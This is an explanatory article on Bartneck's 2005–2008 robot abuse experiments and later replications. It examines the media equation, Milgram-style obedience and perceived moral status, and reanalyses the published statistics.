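# Christoph Bartneck's robot abuse experiments and the limits of the media equation

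## The media equation, Milgram's experiments and the question put to robots

Robot abuse is physical or verbal treatment of a robot that would count as abuse if done to a person or an animal, whether or not the robot can suffer. In laboratory experiments between 2005 and 2008, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands ordered people to give a robot electric shocks, to smash one with a hammer and to switch one off while it begged to stay on. They wanted to find out when people stop treating machines the way they treat each other.

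Bartneck, born in 1973, trained in industrial design and computer science and earned a doctorate at Eindhoven, where he became an assistant professor of industrial design. He moved to New Zealand in December 2010 and is now a professor at the University of Canterbury. He has published books on human-robot interaction and on Lego figures.

The first of the Eindhoven experiments combined the media equation, a 1990s theory about how people treat computers, with the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the early 1960s.

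### Polite to a computer

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, claim that people respond to computers, television and other media as they respond to real people and places. They supported the claim with 35 studies. They took published findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the original experiments again.

Voters give kinder answers to a mayor who asks "How am I doing?" than to a pollster who asks about the mayor. Reeves and Nass tested whether people are also more polite about a computer when that computer presents the questions. Twenty-two experienced computer users took part one at a time, each using a machine that displayed only text and buttons in black and white. It presented twenty facts about American life, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, gave a test, marked the answers, and then displayed praise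 for its own performance as a tutor. The facts, their order and the praise were the same for everyone. Half the participants then rated the session on that computer, using 22 adjectives such as "competent" and "friendly", while the other half answered the same questions on a second computer across the room.

Those who answered on the computer that had taught them gave more positive ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Their answers also varied less, which Reeves and Nass had predicted because they expected polite answers to be more alike than honest ones. When the experimenters explained this afterwards, every participant denied that they would ever change an evaluation to be polite to a computer. The pattern also appeared when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer and when the computers spoke aloud.

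Reeves and Nass claim that people automatically apply social rules to anything that gives off a few social cues, because for nearly all of human history whatever behaved socially was a person. They distinguish this from anthropomorphism, the belief that computers are persons, which they think is rare. They also answered the objection that participants were being polite to the programmer. Participants who used two computers assumed that one programmer had written the software for both, so if they were being polite to the programmer, they should have been polite on both machines.

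Reeves and Nass accept that people can override the social response by thinking about it, though this takes effort and tends to fail when they are tired or distracted. This exception makes the theory hard to disprove, since a researcher can attribute almost any negative result to participants who stopped to think.

### Later tests

The best-known negative result comes from *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, in which Heyselaar (2023) repeated the 1994 version of the politeness experiment by Nass's group. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the name most researchers now use for the theory.) In 1994, with ten people per group, those who answered on the same computer scored 5.6 on an index of positive evaluation and those who switched computers scored 4.5. Heyselaar tested 132 people and got 5.7 in both groups.

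Heyselaar suggests that the effect occurs with new technology and fades as people get used to it. This is plausible for desktop computers, because in the early 1990s even daily users mostly typed documents and e-mail, and a computer that evaluated them was a novelty. It works less well as a general rule, because Heyselaar has to count text chatbots in 2003 and robots in 2021 as no longer novel, and few people in 2021 had spent much time with a social robot. Heyselaar also raises a rival explanation, that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers share data. Both groups did score about the same as the polite group of 1994, but this is weak evidence because the two samples were taken nearly thirty years apart and on different continents.

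The evidence for chatbots is mixed. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, an August 2026 paper on how people talk to large language models, accepts the result for desktops but predicts that the effect still holds for chatbots, because they are newer and give richer social cues. Some support comes from an experiment described in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. People told a chatbot more about themselves when the researchers had introduced it as a human, although most suspected that it was a chatbot. Reeves and Nass described this kind of response, in which people react socially to a machine without believing that it is human.

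Other results suggest a weaker or less stable effect. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-repeat of a 2019 study, found that humanlike wording still gives users a stronger sense of social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than before. According to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), Lazebnik and colleagues found in 2025 that politeness toward AI declines during an interaction, and faster than politeness between humans. The original experiments typically consisted of a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, as *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out, so they could hardly have detected this decline.

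*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or an artificial partner (a chatbot, a virtual character or a robot) that performed equally well. People trusted and adapted to the artificial partners about as much as the human ones, and did their own tasks about as well with either. But they helped the artificial partners less, showed less moral concern for them, and credited them with less agency and responsibility. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value artificial agents as highly as humans for their usefulness, but less for their own sake. They searched the literature in February 2024, so the review doesn't cover the chatbots of the past two years.

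If this is right, the media equation holds fairly well for cooperation but much less well for moral matters such as robot abuse.

### Moral status and perceived moral status

Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that one can wrong it. A car has no moral status, so someone who scratches it wrongs the owner, not the car. Perceived moral status is the status that people grant to a thing in what they say or do. People can grant moral status to a thing that has none, or deny it to a thing that has it.

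Broadbent (2017), in *Interactions With Robots*, describes a 2012 experiment by Kahn and colleagues in which children talked and played with a robot called Robovie, and hugged it. The experimenter then interrupted to put the robot in a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and that it was afraid of the dark. Fewer than half of the children thought it was all right to put the robot in the closet, while all of them thought it was all right to put a broom there and wrong to put a human there. Robovie almost certainly had no fears, which means that many of the children attributed to it a moral status it did not have.

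Animals are the opposite case. Harris (2022) recounts in *The History of AI Rights Research* that Descartes discussed the capacities and moral value of animals by reference to how machines work. Someone who concludes that a dog is only a machine can beat it and believe that this wrongs nobody. If dogs feel pain, as hardly anyone now doubts, the dog has a moral status that this person fails to see.

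Experiments on robot abuse measure only a robot's perceived moral status. Even if every participant hit the robot, or every participant refused, that would be no evidence of whether it can be hurt. Perceived moral status is also hard to measure, because people may say one thing and do another. Participants in the politeness experiment acted as if they could hurt the computer's feelings, then denied it.

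### Milgram's obedience experiments

Politeness takes very little effort, so to find out how far people will go against someone's interests, Bartneck used a procedure that Milgram (1963) first described in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*.

1. A member of the public arrives at what looks like a study of learning and takes the part of the teacher. The learner, apparently another volunteer, is in fact working with Milgram.
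2. The teacher reads out pairs of words and tests whether the learner remembers them. Each mistake earns an electric shock.
3. The teacher gives the shocks from a console with 30 switches, which rise in steps of 15 volts to 450 and carry labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The teacher first feels a real sample shock of 45 volts, according to PsychWiki's *Milgram's Study of Obedience*. The learner never receives any.
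4. After every mistake the teacher announces the voltage and moves up one switch.
5. The learner protests from a script, and at 150 volts first demands to be let go.
6. If the teacher hesitates, the experimenter answers with four set phrases, which begin with "Please continue" and end with "You have no other choice, you must go on".
7. The session ends when the teacher refuses outright, or after three shocks at 450 volts.

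Psychiatrists who heard the plan in advance expected about one person in a thousand to reach the top of the console, as Milgram, in *The Perils of Obedience*, recalls. In most of the early versions around half the participants or more did so. The share fell, though, as the learner came closer. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, give the figures from Milgram's archive:

| Experiment | Position of the learner | Went to 450 volts |
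|---|---|---|
| 1. No feedback | Next room, does not cry out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| 2. Voice feedback | Next room, cries out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| 3. Proximity | Same room as the teacher | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| 4. Touch | Same room, teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The 65 percent obedience rate often quoted in textbooks comes from Milgram's first experiment. Bartneck copied the third, in which the rate was 40 percent, so that is the figure to compare with his results. Milgram ran the series between August 1961 and May 1962. Bartneck and his Eindhoven colleague Jun Hu later dated it to the 1970s, perhaps because Milgram's book about it came out in 1974.

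Distance may not account for all of the fall in obedience shown in the table. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb, quoted by Medical Xpress (2024), objects that Milgram ran separate experiments at different times and then compared their results, so something other than distance may have changed between them. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and found that closeness to the learner did influence obedience. But in all the conditions outside these four, the learner sat in the next room, as in the second experiment, so the pooled analysis relies on the same comparison. The same caution applies to comparing a new experiment, run decades later in another country, with Milgram's 40 percent.

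Obedience is also a poor guide to what a participant thinks of the victim. Many of Milgram's participants seem to have granted the learner full moral status even though they obeyed. They showed strong signs of tension as they kept pressing the switches, which would be odd if they thought he didn't matter.

### Bartneck's question

The first workshops on the abuse of computer agents (chatbots, animated characters and robots) took place in 2005, one of them in Rome as part of the Interact conference on human-computer interaction. In December 2008 the journal *Interaction Studies* ran a special section on the subject, which Bartneck, Brahnam and colleagues (2008) introduced in the editorial *Misuse and abuse of interactive technologies*.

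Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues wrote *Robot Abuse* (2005) for the Rome workshop. They expected the media equation to apply to robots, which often have humanlike bodies and behaviour, and asked when the illusion breaks and people again see a machine they can sell or tear apart with a clear conscience. They reasoned that ordinary politeness would not reveal that point and that only an extreme situation might. Abusing people to get a human comparison would be unethical, but Milgram had already collected one, so the remaining step was to put a robot in the learner's role.

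If the media equation held completely, Bartneck and colleagues wrote, "humans should be as cruel to robots as they are towards humans". They should also be no crueller. In Milgram's Proximity experiment, about four participants in ten continued to 450 volts, so about the same share should do so with a robot. A share well above or below that would count against the equation.

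## The 2005 experiment: ordering people to shock a robot

Bartneck ran the experiment in a laboratory at Eindhoven with Chioke Rosalia, Rutger Menges and Inez Deckers. As far as Harris could establish, their paper was the first in human-robot interaction research to use the term "robot abuse", though few people cited it until about 2013.

### Procedure and result

The 20 participants were students or employees of the university, and each received five euros. Each participant sat at a table facing a robot that could show emotions on its face, shake its arms and speak through a loudspeaker in a synthesized voice. Cables connected the robot to a console, which the participant used to set the voltage and give the shocks.

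The experimenter explained that the robot had a new emotional learning algorithm that was sensitive to electricity. The participant had to teach it 20 word combinations, give it a shock after every mistake, and raise the voltage by 15 volts each time. The experimenter added that the participant must keep giving shocks even if the robot refused to continue.

As the voltage rose, the robot moved more violently and protested in lines modelled on Milgram's script, such as "Please, please stop" and "My circuits cannot handle the voltage". If a participant wanted to stop, the experimenter, who stayed in the room, urged them to continue, up to three times. The session ended when the participant still refused after that, or at 450 volts. (Getting to 450 in steps of 15 takes 30 mistakes, so the robot presumably went through its 20 combinations more than once.)

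All 20 participants went to 450 volts. Bartneck and colleagues write that the participants showed compassion for the robot, but that the experimenter's urging was always enough to keep them going. The researchers don't report how many participants hesitated or when, and they measured only the voltage of the last shock.

They concluded that people have fewer concerns about abusing robots than about abusing humans, and that the media equation therefore has limits. In a companion paper, *Cruelty towards robots*, Rosalia, Menges and colleagues (2005) made the stronger claim that participants went "a lot further in torturing the robot" than Milgram's had gone with a person. Bartneck and Hu (2008) republished the data as the first of two experiments in *Exploring the abuse of robots*. They wrote more cautiously that the media equation "may have its limits", and confined the comparison to the people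 in the two studies.

### The statistics

Bartneck and colleagues compared their 20 participants with the 40 in Milgram's Proximity condition. The mean last shock was 450 volts for the robot and 315 for the human learner. They tested this difference with an analysis of variance, which compares the gap between group averages with the spread of scores within each group. The difference was statistically significant (F(1,58) = 22.352, p < .001).

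This test is valid only if the scores vary about equally in both groups, and in the robot group they didn't vary at all. The standard deviation among Milgram's participants, calculated from the F value, was about 127 volts. The mistake did not exaggerate the result. Welch's version of the test, which does not require equal spread, gives a t value of about 6.7, while the original analysis is equivalent to a t of 4.7. But an average is a poor summary of scores that cluster at the top of a scale, so it makes more sense to count how many people reached the maximum.

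Altogether 36 of the 60 participants reached 450 volts: 20 of 20 with the robot and 16 of 40 with the human. Suppose that the type of learner made no difference, so that these 36 people were scattered over the two groups at random. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that all 20 people in the robot group would be among them:

C(36,20) / C(60,20) ≈ 0.0000017

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The result is about 1.7 in a million.

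With all 20 participants going to the end, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of obedience with the robot runs from about 83 to 100 percent. If the true rate were 83 percent, a result of 20 out of 20 would occur only about 2.5 percent of the time, since 0.83^20 is about 0.025. The same kind of interval for Milgram's 16 out of 40 runs from roughly 25 to 57 percent, well below the interval for the robot.

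Some later authors instead compare the robot result with the 65 percent from Milgram's first experiment. Even with that comparison, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 750 times.

Chance in who took part therefore does not plausibly explain the difference. But these calculations treat the participants as two groups in one experiment, although the studies took place decades apart on different continents, and Bartneck recruited only people from a technical university. Haslam and colleagues found that obedience within Milgram's own series depended on how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, and nobody knows how the Eindhoven experimenter compared with Milgram's on any of these.

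A recent Polish experiment illustrates how much the obedience rate with a human learner can vary. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), either a person or a humanoid robot gave the orders, and the learner was supposedly human. According to Science in Poland, two people in each group withdrew, so about 90 percent obeyed to the end. If Bartneck's human comparison group had been 18 out of 20 instead of 16 out of 40, a perfect score with the robot would have meant very little, because chance would produce that gap about one time in four. But the Polish console was much shorter than Milgram's, and refusals at the seventh, eighth and ninth buttons already counted as late. The 90 percent therefore can't replace Milgram's 40 percent, but it does mean that a comparison with 40 percent needs a human group from the same laboratory,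 which Bartneck could not have had without repeating Milgram's deception on people.

### Why everyone went to the end

The obvious explanation is that participants didn't see the robot as a victim. If they gave it little or no moral status, they had no reason to defy the experimenter for its sake. Their compassion suggests that they saw it as more than an appliance, but people also feel sorry for film characters without thinking that anyone is being hurt.

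They may also have doubted that the shocks did anything. Robots run on electricity, and the cover story presented the shocks as input to a learning algorithm, so a participant could reasonably have taken 450 volts as a strong error signal. In *Punishable AI*, Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020) report, citing the companion paper, that participants did question whether the shocks had any real effect on the robot. This matters a lot for the comparison with Milgram, whose results depend on the teacher believing that the shocks hurt. Someone who thinks the shocks are harmless can go to 450 volts regardless of the moral status they grant the robot.

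Rossmy and colleagues tried to remove this doubt by using visible damage. Their study seems to be the later work most similar to the 2005 experiment. Twenty participants supervised a six-legged walking robot and punished it whenever it strayed from a marked path. They scolded it in the first two trials, shone a flashlight at its light sensor in the next two, and in the last three had to snap off one of its legs each time. The robot trembled when they shone the light at it or broke a leg. When participants hesitated, an experimenter gave set replies and stopped after a third refusal in the same trial.

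Participants preferred the more abstract punishments and felt uncomfortable with the ones that resembled punishing a living thing. This suggests that visible damage bothers people in a way that a voltage reading may not. But Rossmy and colleagues had made the robot look like an insect so that people would find the punishments more acceptable, and they had no human group either.

Participants may also have trusted the university with its own robot. The experimenter presumably knew how much shock the robot could take, and the university would bear the loss if it broke. Bartneck and Hu say that people who regard a robot as a machine should have little difficulty destroying it as long as the owner gives permission. Milgram's participants could also tell themselves that the scientist knew best, but the argument is much better for a robot, because an engineer can know the limits of a circuit and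 no psychologist could know how much shock a stranger's heart would stand.

The instructions made this kind of trust easier. The experimenter had mentioned beforehand that the robot might refuse to continue, so the experiment had already allowed for a refusal. In Milgram's version, the learner's demand to be let go came as a surprise, and the experimenter dealt with it only when the teacher turned to him. I expect the advance warning alone would raise obedience, even with a human learner.

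Finally, the participants may have been obedient people in a setting that encouraged obedience. They studied or worked at the institution giving the orders, and the Polish figures make it plausible that most of them would have continued to high voltages with a human too.

The experimenters could have helped separate these explanations by asking participants at the end of each session whether they thought the shocks damaged the robot, whether it could feel them, and who would be at fault if it broke. Without those answers, the experiment is decent evidence that people will shock a protesting robot when told to, but much weaker evidence about what moral status they think it has.

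Bartneck and Hu raised a different problem, a ceiling effect, which is the loss of information when participants reach the top of a scale. Everyone stopped at 450 volts because the console went no higher. Some might have done far worse to the robot, while others might have been close to refusing. The ceiling may hide part of the difference from Milgram's group, but it doesn't cast doubt on that difference. It would, however, make the procedure useless for comparing robots, since two robots that people regarded quite differently could both score 20 out of 20. Bartneck and Hu therefore moved on to a harsher task, destroying a robot with a hammer.

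They also offered two possible readings of the media equation's "limitation". The first is that the equation applies to other ways of interacting with machines but not to abuse, so people would be polite to a robot and cooperate with it, yet not extend to it the rule against hurting others. The second is that people do treat a robot as a social actor, but "social actor" means something different for a robot than for a human, even when the robot has a humanlike body and behaviour. The 2005 data fit both readings, but the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues fits the first better. Both readings depend on the experiment having revealed a limitation, which is doubtful if participants didn't believe the shocks were real.

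### A virtual learner

In July and August 2005, a group at University College London ran a version of Milgram's experiment with a virtual learner instead of a robot. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) describe how participants faced a life-sized virtual woman in a room with projected walls. She answered 32 questions, 20 of them incorrectly, and each wrong answer brought a stronger shock. All participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real.

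Twenty-three participants saw and heard her throughout, including her protests. For the other 11, a partition closed after the introductions, and she then answered only in text and never protested. Bartneck and Hu mistakenly reported that 17 of 20 participants went to the end. They later appended a correction to the web version, stating that 17 of the 23 who saw her throughout did so, as did all 11 of the others.

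| | Saw and heard the learner (23) | Text only (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Thought of stopping before the end | 12 | 1 |
| Mean heart rate at rest, early and late in the session | 70, 74, 78 | 78, 82, 79 |
| Median wait before declaring silence "incorrect" at question 28 | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Repeated question 28 | 8 | 0 |

The number who quit is weak evidence of an effect. If seeing the learner made no difference, all six early stoppers would still be in the larger group about 7.5 percent of the time. Slater and colleagues excluded one person who stopped after five shocks and another who knew Milgram's work and had decided in advance to leave early. If both count as refusals, 17 of 25 people, or 68 percent, continued to the end.

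The bodily measures and the waiting times are better evidence. Skin conductance, which rises with arousal, was higher among those who saw the woman, mainly at the later shocks, when her distress was greatest. Heart rate rose in both groups at the start but kept rising only in those who saw her. At question 28 she stared at the participant without answering. People waited and read the question out again, even though the rules said to treat silence as a wrong answer. Two participants admitted to stressing the correct answers to help her.

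Some of this stress could be a reaction to an unpleasant scene, as with a violent film. It is harder to explain that way why participants waited and helped, because people don't try to help a character in a film. But the groups differed in sight, sound and protest all at once, so nobody can tell which of these produced the effect.

A larger follow-up had a similar result. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) describes a virtual version of the experiment with 40 participants. According to Microsoft's *Would You Give a Virtual Electric Shock to an Avatar?*, 85 percent completed the task, but they showed measurable stress and tried to help the learner by cheating.

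These experiments weaken the 2005 conclusion, because most participants who finished still responded in some respects as if the virtual learner were real. Slater and colleagues would have missed nearly all of this if they had recorded only the last shock, as Bartneck did. The compassion in Eindhoven may have been the same kind of response, but without measurements we cannot know how strong it was.

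In London, 6 of 23 participants stopped early with the virtual woman, while none of the 20 in Eindhoven did with the robot. This may not mean that people spare a virtual woman more readily than a physical robot, because the pressure to continue was very different. When participants in London asked what to do, the experimenter told them that continuing was best for the experiment but that they could stop whenever they wanted. In Eindhoven, the experimenter there urged them to go on.

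### Letting participants set the punishment

In the experiments described so far, an experimenter decided how severe each punishment would be. A critic can fairly object that this measures obedience and is weak evidence of how people would treat a robot if the choice were theirs. Bartneck and three colleagues addressed this in a New Zealand experiment, published in 2021, that let participants choose the severity.

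A Nao, a childlike humanoid robot a little under 60 centimetres tall, looked at pictures of faces and guessed the emotion in each. After every guess, the participant set the robot's energy supply from 0 to 100. With less energy, its lights dimmed and its speech slurred. There were three practice rounds and ten real ones. The measure of punishment was the average energy a participant allowed after wrong answers, with lower numbers meaning harsher treatment.

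The researchers varied three things. Some participants decided for themselves which emotion was correct, which gave them a sense of power, while others had to accept the answer they were given. Some watched a video that ended with 20 seconds of warnings about robots and AI. Finally, 143 people interacted with an animated Nao online, while 74 sat in front of a real one.

Averaged over the four groups in each setting, participants left the virtual robot with about 42 points of energy after a mistake and the physical robot with about 54. The gap was much smaller among people who had both the sense of power and the warning, at 47 and 50 points. The average in every group was far from the harshest setting, whereas all 20 participants in Eindhoven went to the maximum. The scales aren't comparable, since dimming a robot's lights is mild next to giving it 450 volts, but the contrast fits the suspicion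 that orders explain much of the 2005 result.

The robot's physical presence may have made people kinder to it than to the virtual robot, but other differences between the two settings may also explain the result. The researchers did not assign people to the settings at random. The online participants were nearly all Americans recruited through a paid-task website, with an average age of 40, while the others came from around a New Zealand campus and averaged about 28. People also tend to behave worse online, where they are anonymous.

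Unlike the 2005 study, the experiment also included a questionnaire on mind attribution, or how far participants credited the robot with the ability to think and feel. Among participants who had to accept the given answers and had not seen the warning, those who saw more of a mind in the robot punished it less. After the warning, this relationship reversed. The researchers suggest that a cleverer robot is more alarming to someone who has just heard about the dangers of robots. This is only a guess, because the warning did not raise participants' scores on a questionnaire about feeling threatened. If the reversal is real, harsh treatment is not a reliable sign that someone sees a robot as a mere thing.

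Choosing a low energy setting isn't necessarily abuse. The participants' job was to give feedback, and some may have thought a low setting was the clearest way to mark an error. The researchers warn against generalising directly to abuse, which involves intent to hurt or humiliate without sufficient provocation.

The New Zealand experiment had no human learner, so it doesn't show whether people punish robots more than they punish each other. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2005 procedure with both a human group and a robot group, and more recent researchers often avoid giving orders. For example, in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone else mistreating robots and asked for their reactions.

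## The 2007 and 2008 studies: destroying a robot and switching one off

Bartneck and Hu (2008) present the hammer experiment as their answer to the ceiling effect in the shock experiment, but Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues had already published the data in *To kill a mockingbird robot* at a robotics conference in March 2007. Both publications describe the same 25 students and give the same test results, so the 2008 article doesn't count as a replication. Its reference list leaves out the earlier paper, and anyone who reads only the 2008 article will take the experiment for a new study.

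The stated reason for the experiment also changed. *Killing a Robot* (Bartneck, 2006) set out the plan in advance, and neither it nor the 2007 paper mentions the shock experiment. Both are about animacy, the degree to which people perceive something as alive. Bartneck expected people who see a robot as alive to hesitate before destroying it, even with the owner's permission. He also expected people to be more reluctant to destroy a robot that behaves intelligently, because we tend to grant more rights to more intelligent animals.

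### Killing a toy robot

The robot was a Crawling Microbug, a cheap toy with two light sensors that crawls towards a flashlight. The researchers made a "stupid" version by turning down one sensor, which made the robot pull to one side. In a pre-test, 16 students steered one of the two versions through four small tasks and then rated its intelligence on a seven-point scale. The stupid robot scored 4.38 and the smart one 4.00, the reverse of what the researchers intended, though the difference was far from statistically significant. The smart robot was already at its best setting, so they turned the stupid robot's weak sensor down to the minimum. They also dropped the tasks, which had given participants a ready-made standard for judging intelligence.

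In the main experiment, researchers told 25 industrial design students they were helping to test genetic algorithms, programs that improve by selection over generations. Each student played with a robot for three minutes while cameras supposedly tracked it. Whatever the robot had done, a laptop then sounded an alarm and reported that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence. The experimenter handed the student a hammer and told them to kill the robot immediately, before it could pass on its genes.

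If a student hesitated, the experimenter said that killing the robot was absolutely necessary for the study. The researchers had glued the batteries in place so that the robot would survive the first blows, and the experimenter repeated the order until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out. Three refusals in a row would have ended the session, but apparently this never happened, since the published damage figures cover all 25 robots.

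Many participants seemed to feel bad about destroying the robot. One said "I didn't like to kill the poor boy", another "The robot is innocent" and another "This is inhumane!" The experimenter had already talked about killing and genes, which accounts for some of this language, but "poor boy" and "innocent" seem to be the participants' own words. Their sympathy didn't stop them, but someone can grant a robot a little moral status and still think the study matters more.

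Almost all participants whose reactions the researchers could review giggled or laughed towards the end. Bartneck and colleagues compare this to the nervous laughter in Milgram's laboratory, where one man said he giggled in reaction to "a totally impossible situation". They take the laughter as a sign that participants believed the set-up. But participants might also have laughed because they found it absurd to kill a toy bug because of its genes.

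### Hits, pieces and gender

The researchers counted the blows and the pieces, and graded the damage on five levels, from scratches to near-total destruction. During the sessions they noticed that women seemed to destroy the robots differently from men, so they added gender to the analysis. This left four small groups, with five women and six men given the stupid robot, and five women and nine men given the smart one. (The web version of the 2008 article misprints the nine as a six, which would total only 22 people.) Bartneck had planned for 40 participants, but there was no money for more robots.

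| Average | Stupid robot (11) | Smart robot (14) | Women (10) | Men (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence, 1 to 7 | 2.50 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 2.80 |
| Hits | 9.64 | 3.36 | 8.10 | 4.80 |
| Pieces | 6.91 | 4.86 | 4.10 | 6.87 |

This time participants rated the smart robot as more intelligent (p = .006). The main finding was that they hit the stupid robot almost three times as often as the smart one (p = .045). The robot's setting did not significantly affect the number of pieces or the level of damage (p = .625 for damage). Men broke the robots into more pieces than women did (p = .009), mostly because the six men with the stupid robot averaged 9.33 pieces.

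The result for hits is fragile. The study used three measures of destruction, so a standard correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about .017. The published p-value also comes from an analysis that uses the logarithm of the number of hits and includes gender. Welch's test on the raw number of hits, without gender, gives a p-value of about .06.

The number of hits is also hard to interpret. Participants had to continue until the robot was dead, so the count partly reflects how many blows they needed. It did not correlate significantly with the number of pieces the robot broke into (r = −.28). Bartneck and colleagues point out that someone who thinks the robot is alive might kill it with one hard blow to spare it suffering, or tap it with gradually increasing force to do as little damage as possible. The videos showed both patterns. A single hard blow could therefore be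 merciful or brutal, and the low number of hits on the smart robot could come from reluctance, mercy or good aim.

Skill with a hammer also affects the number of hits. Women rated the robots as more intelligent than men did, yet on average hit them more often, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers thought the women had more difficulty with the hammer, and Bartneck and Hu later suggested that the women had had less practice. The robot could apparently still crawl when the hammering began, and the sensor setting changed how it crawled, so one version may also have been harder to hit.

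Bartneck and colleagues also consider that a smart robot may look more expensive, and that people are more careful with expensive things. They reply that if people think something is alive, they will worry about taking a life before they worry about money. But that assumes participants saw the robot as alive, which the experiment was supposed to test, and there was no animacy questionnaire. The researchers had also meant to time how long people hesitated and to count how often the experimenter had to urge them on, but a camera fault made this impossible. According to the 2007 paper, the camera recorded no sound; according to the 2008 article, the sound was missing for two thirds of the participants.

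The researchers also claim that destructive behaviour "predicted" which robot a participant had been given. They fitted a statistical rule to classify each robot as smart or stupid from the number of hits and the number of pieces. It was right for 8 of the 11 stupid robots and 11 of the 14 smart ones, or 19 of 25 in total. They call this 76 percent "well above the 50% chance level".

But 14 of the 25 robots were smart, so always guessing "smart" would be right 56 percent of the time. That is a better comparison than 50 percent. The researchers also scored the rule on the same 25 people they had used to fit it, so its score could reflect chance patterns in their data. Even if hits and pieces were random numbers, a rule fitted this way would get roughly 60 percent right on average. A fair test would apply the rule to new participants.

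### Switching off the iCat

At the same conference, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) presented a less wasteful method in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* The title comes from the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey* while an astronaut shuts it down.

The robot was the iCat, a 38-centimetre robotic cat with a movable face, made by Philips. Participants read beforehand that they would play a game with the robot and then switch it off, which would erase its memory and personality forever. They partnered with it for eight minutes of Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden combination of colours. An experimenter in another room controlled the robot, which gave either good or poor suggestions and was either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

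The experimenter then told the participant by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off. The robot immediately began to plead with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" To switch it off, the participant had to turn a dial through 300 degrees. The robot's speech slowed as the dial turned and sped up again if the participant turned it back. The participant was alone with the robot and the experimenter did not repeat the instruction, so the participant could choose to leave the robot on.

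Forty-nine people took part, most of them connected with the university. The researchers excluded seven because a software error gave them the same puzzle repeatedly, and four because of other irregularities. All 38 of the rest switched the robot off. The average time they took, with the number of people in brackets, was:

| | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 34.5 seconds (8) | 15.3 seconds (8) |
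| Unintelligent | 17.7 seconds (11) | 11.8 seconds (11) |

Both intelligence (p = .048) and agreeableness (p = .015) significantly affected how long people took to switch the robot off. Timing people improved on the shock experiment because it could reveal differences between robots even though everyone obeyed. But the clock started with the experimenter's instruction, so the times include the robot's pleading. The paper doesn't give the length of the plea or say whether the agreeable robot pleaded differently. The longest average also comes from only eight people, whose times varied a lot (the standard deviation was 23 seconds).

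Bartneck and colleagues read the result as support for the media equation. Reeves and Nass had found that people give more help to a computer that has worked hard for them, as they would with a person, and participants here seemed to hesitate longer over a robot that had helped them more. People who played with the intelligent robot said they liked playing less, so gratitude for a pleasant game doesn't explain the hesitation.

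This result is compatible with the 2005 conclusion that the media equation has limits, because the two experiments make different comparisons. In 2005 the researchers found that people treated a robot worse than a human, while in 2007 they compared robots with each other and found that people were slower to switch off the more helpful and polite ones. Both findings can be true if people apply social rules to robots but give them much less weight than they do with humans. The 2007 result supports only the weaker claim that social cues influence how people treat machines, since participants still erased the robot's memory and personality after half a minute of pleading, which hardly anyone would do to a person.

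Bartneck and colleagues also conclude that participants saw the intelligent robot as more alive. They argue that returning a favour makes sense only if being switched off is bad for the robot, which it can be only if the robot is to some degree alive. This is a strange argument to combine with the media equation, according to which social responses to machines don't depend on such beliefs. If the media equation is right, someone can hesitate out of habit without seeing the robot as alive. The hammer paper had mentioned an animacy questionnaire for this experiment, which could have helped test the conclusion, but the switch-off paper reports no results from one.

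### When people leave the robot on

Eleven years later, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) got a different result in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants ...*. Their participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. For some, the robot joked and talked about itself, while for others it was polite but impersonal. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half the participants, the robot objected and said it was scared that it would not get light again.

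Of the 43 people whose robot objected, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot did not object. The robot's earlier chattiness had no significant effect on the decision. Among the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Other reasons, such as having a free choice, curiosity about what it would do next, or fear of doing something wrong, had little to do with the robot's interests.

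In 2007, none of 38 people left a pleading robot on. If both experiments had the same underlying rate, a split of 0 and 13 would occur only about once in 10,000 times, so the procedures or participants must have differed in some way that mattered. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* offers an easy explanation, that an observing scientist forced the 2007 participants to obey. This is wrong, because they were alone and nobody pressed them. But they did have an instruction, and they had known from the start that they would switch the robot off. Horstmann's participants had only an offer, which came as a surprise. (Even so, when asked whether it felt like a request or a free choice, they gave an average answer near the middle of the scale.)

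The stakes were apparently higher in 2007, when switching off meant permanent erasure, yet every participant switched the robot off. This suggests the instruction mattered more than what participants thought would happen to the robot. But the robots and their pleas also differed, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

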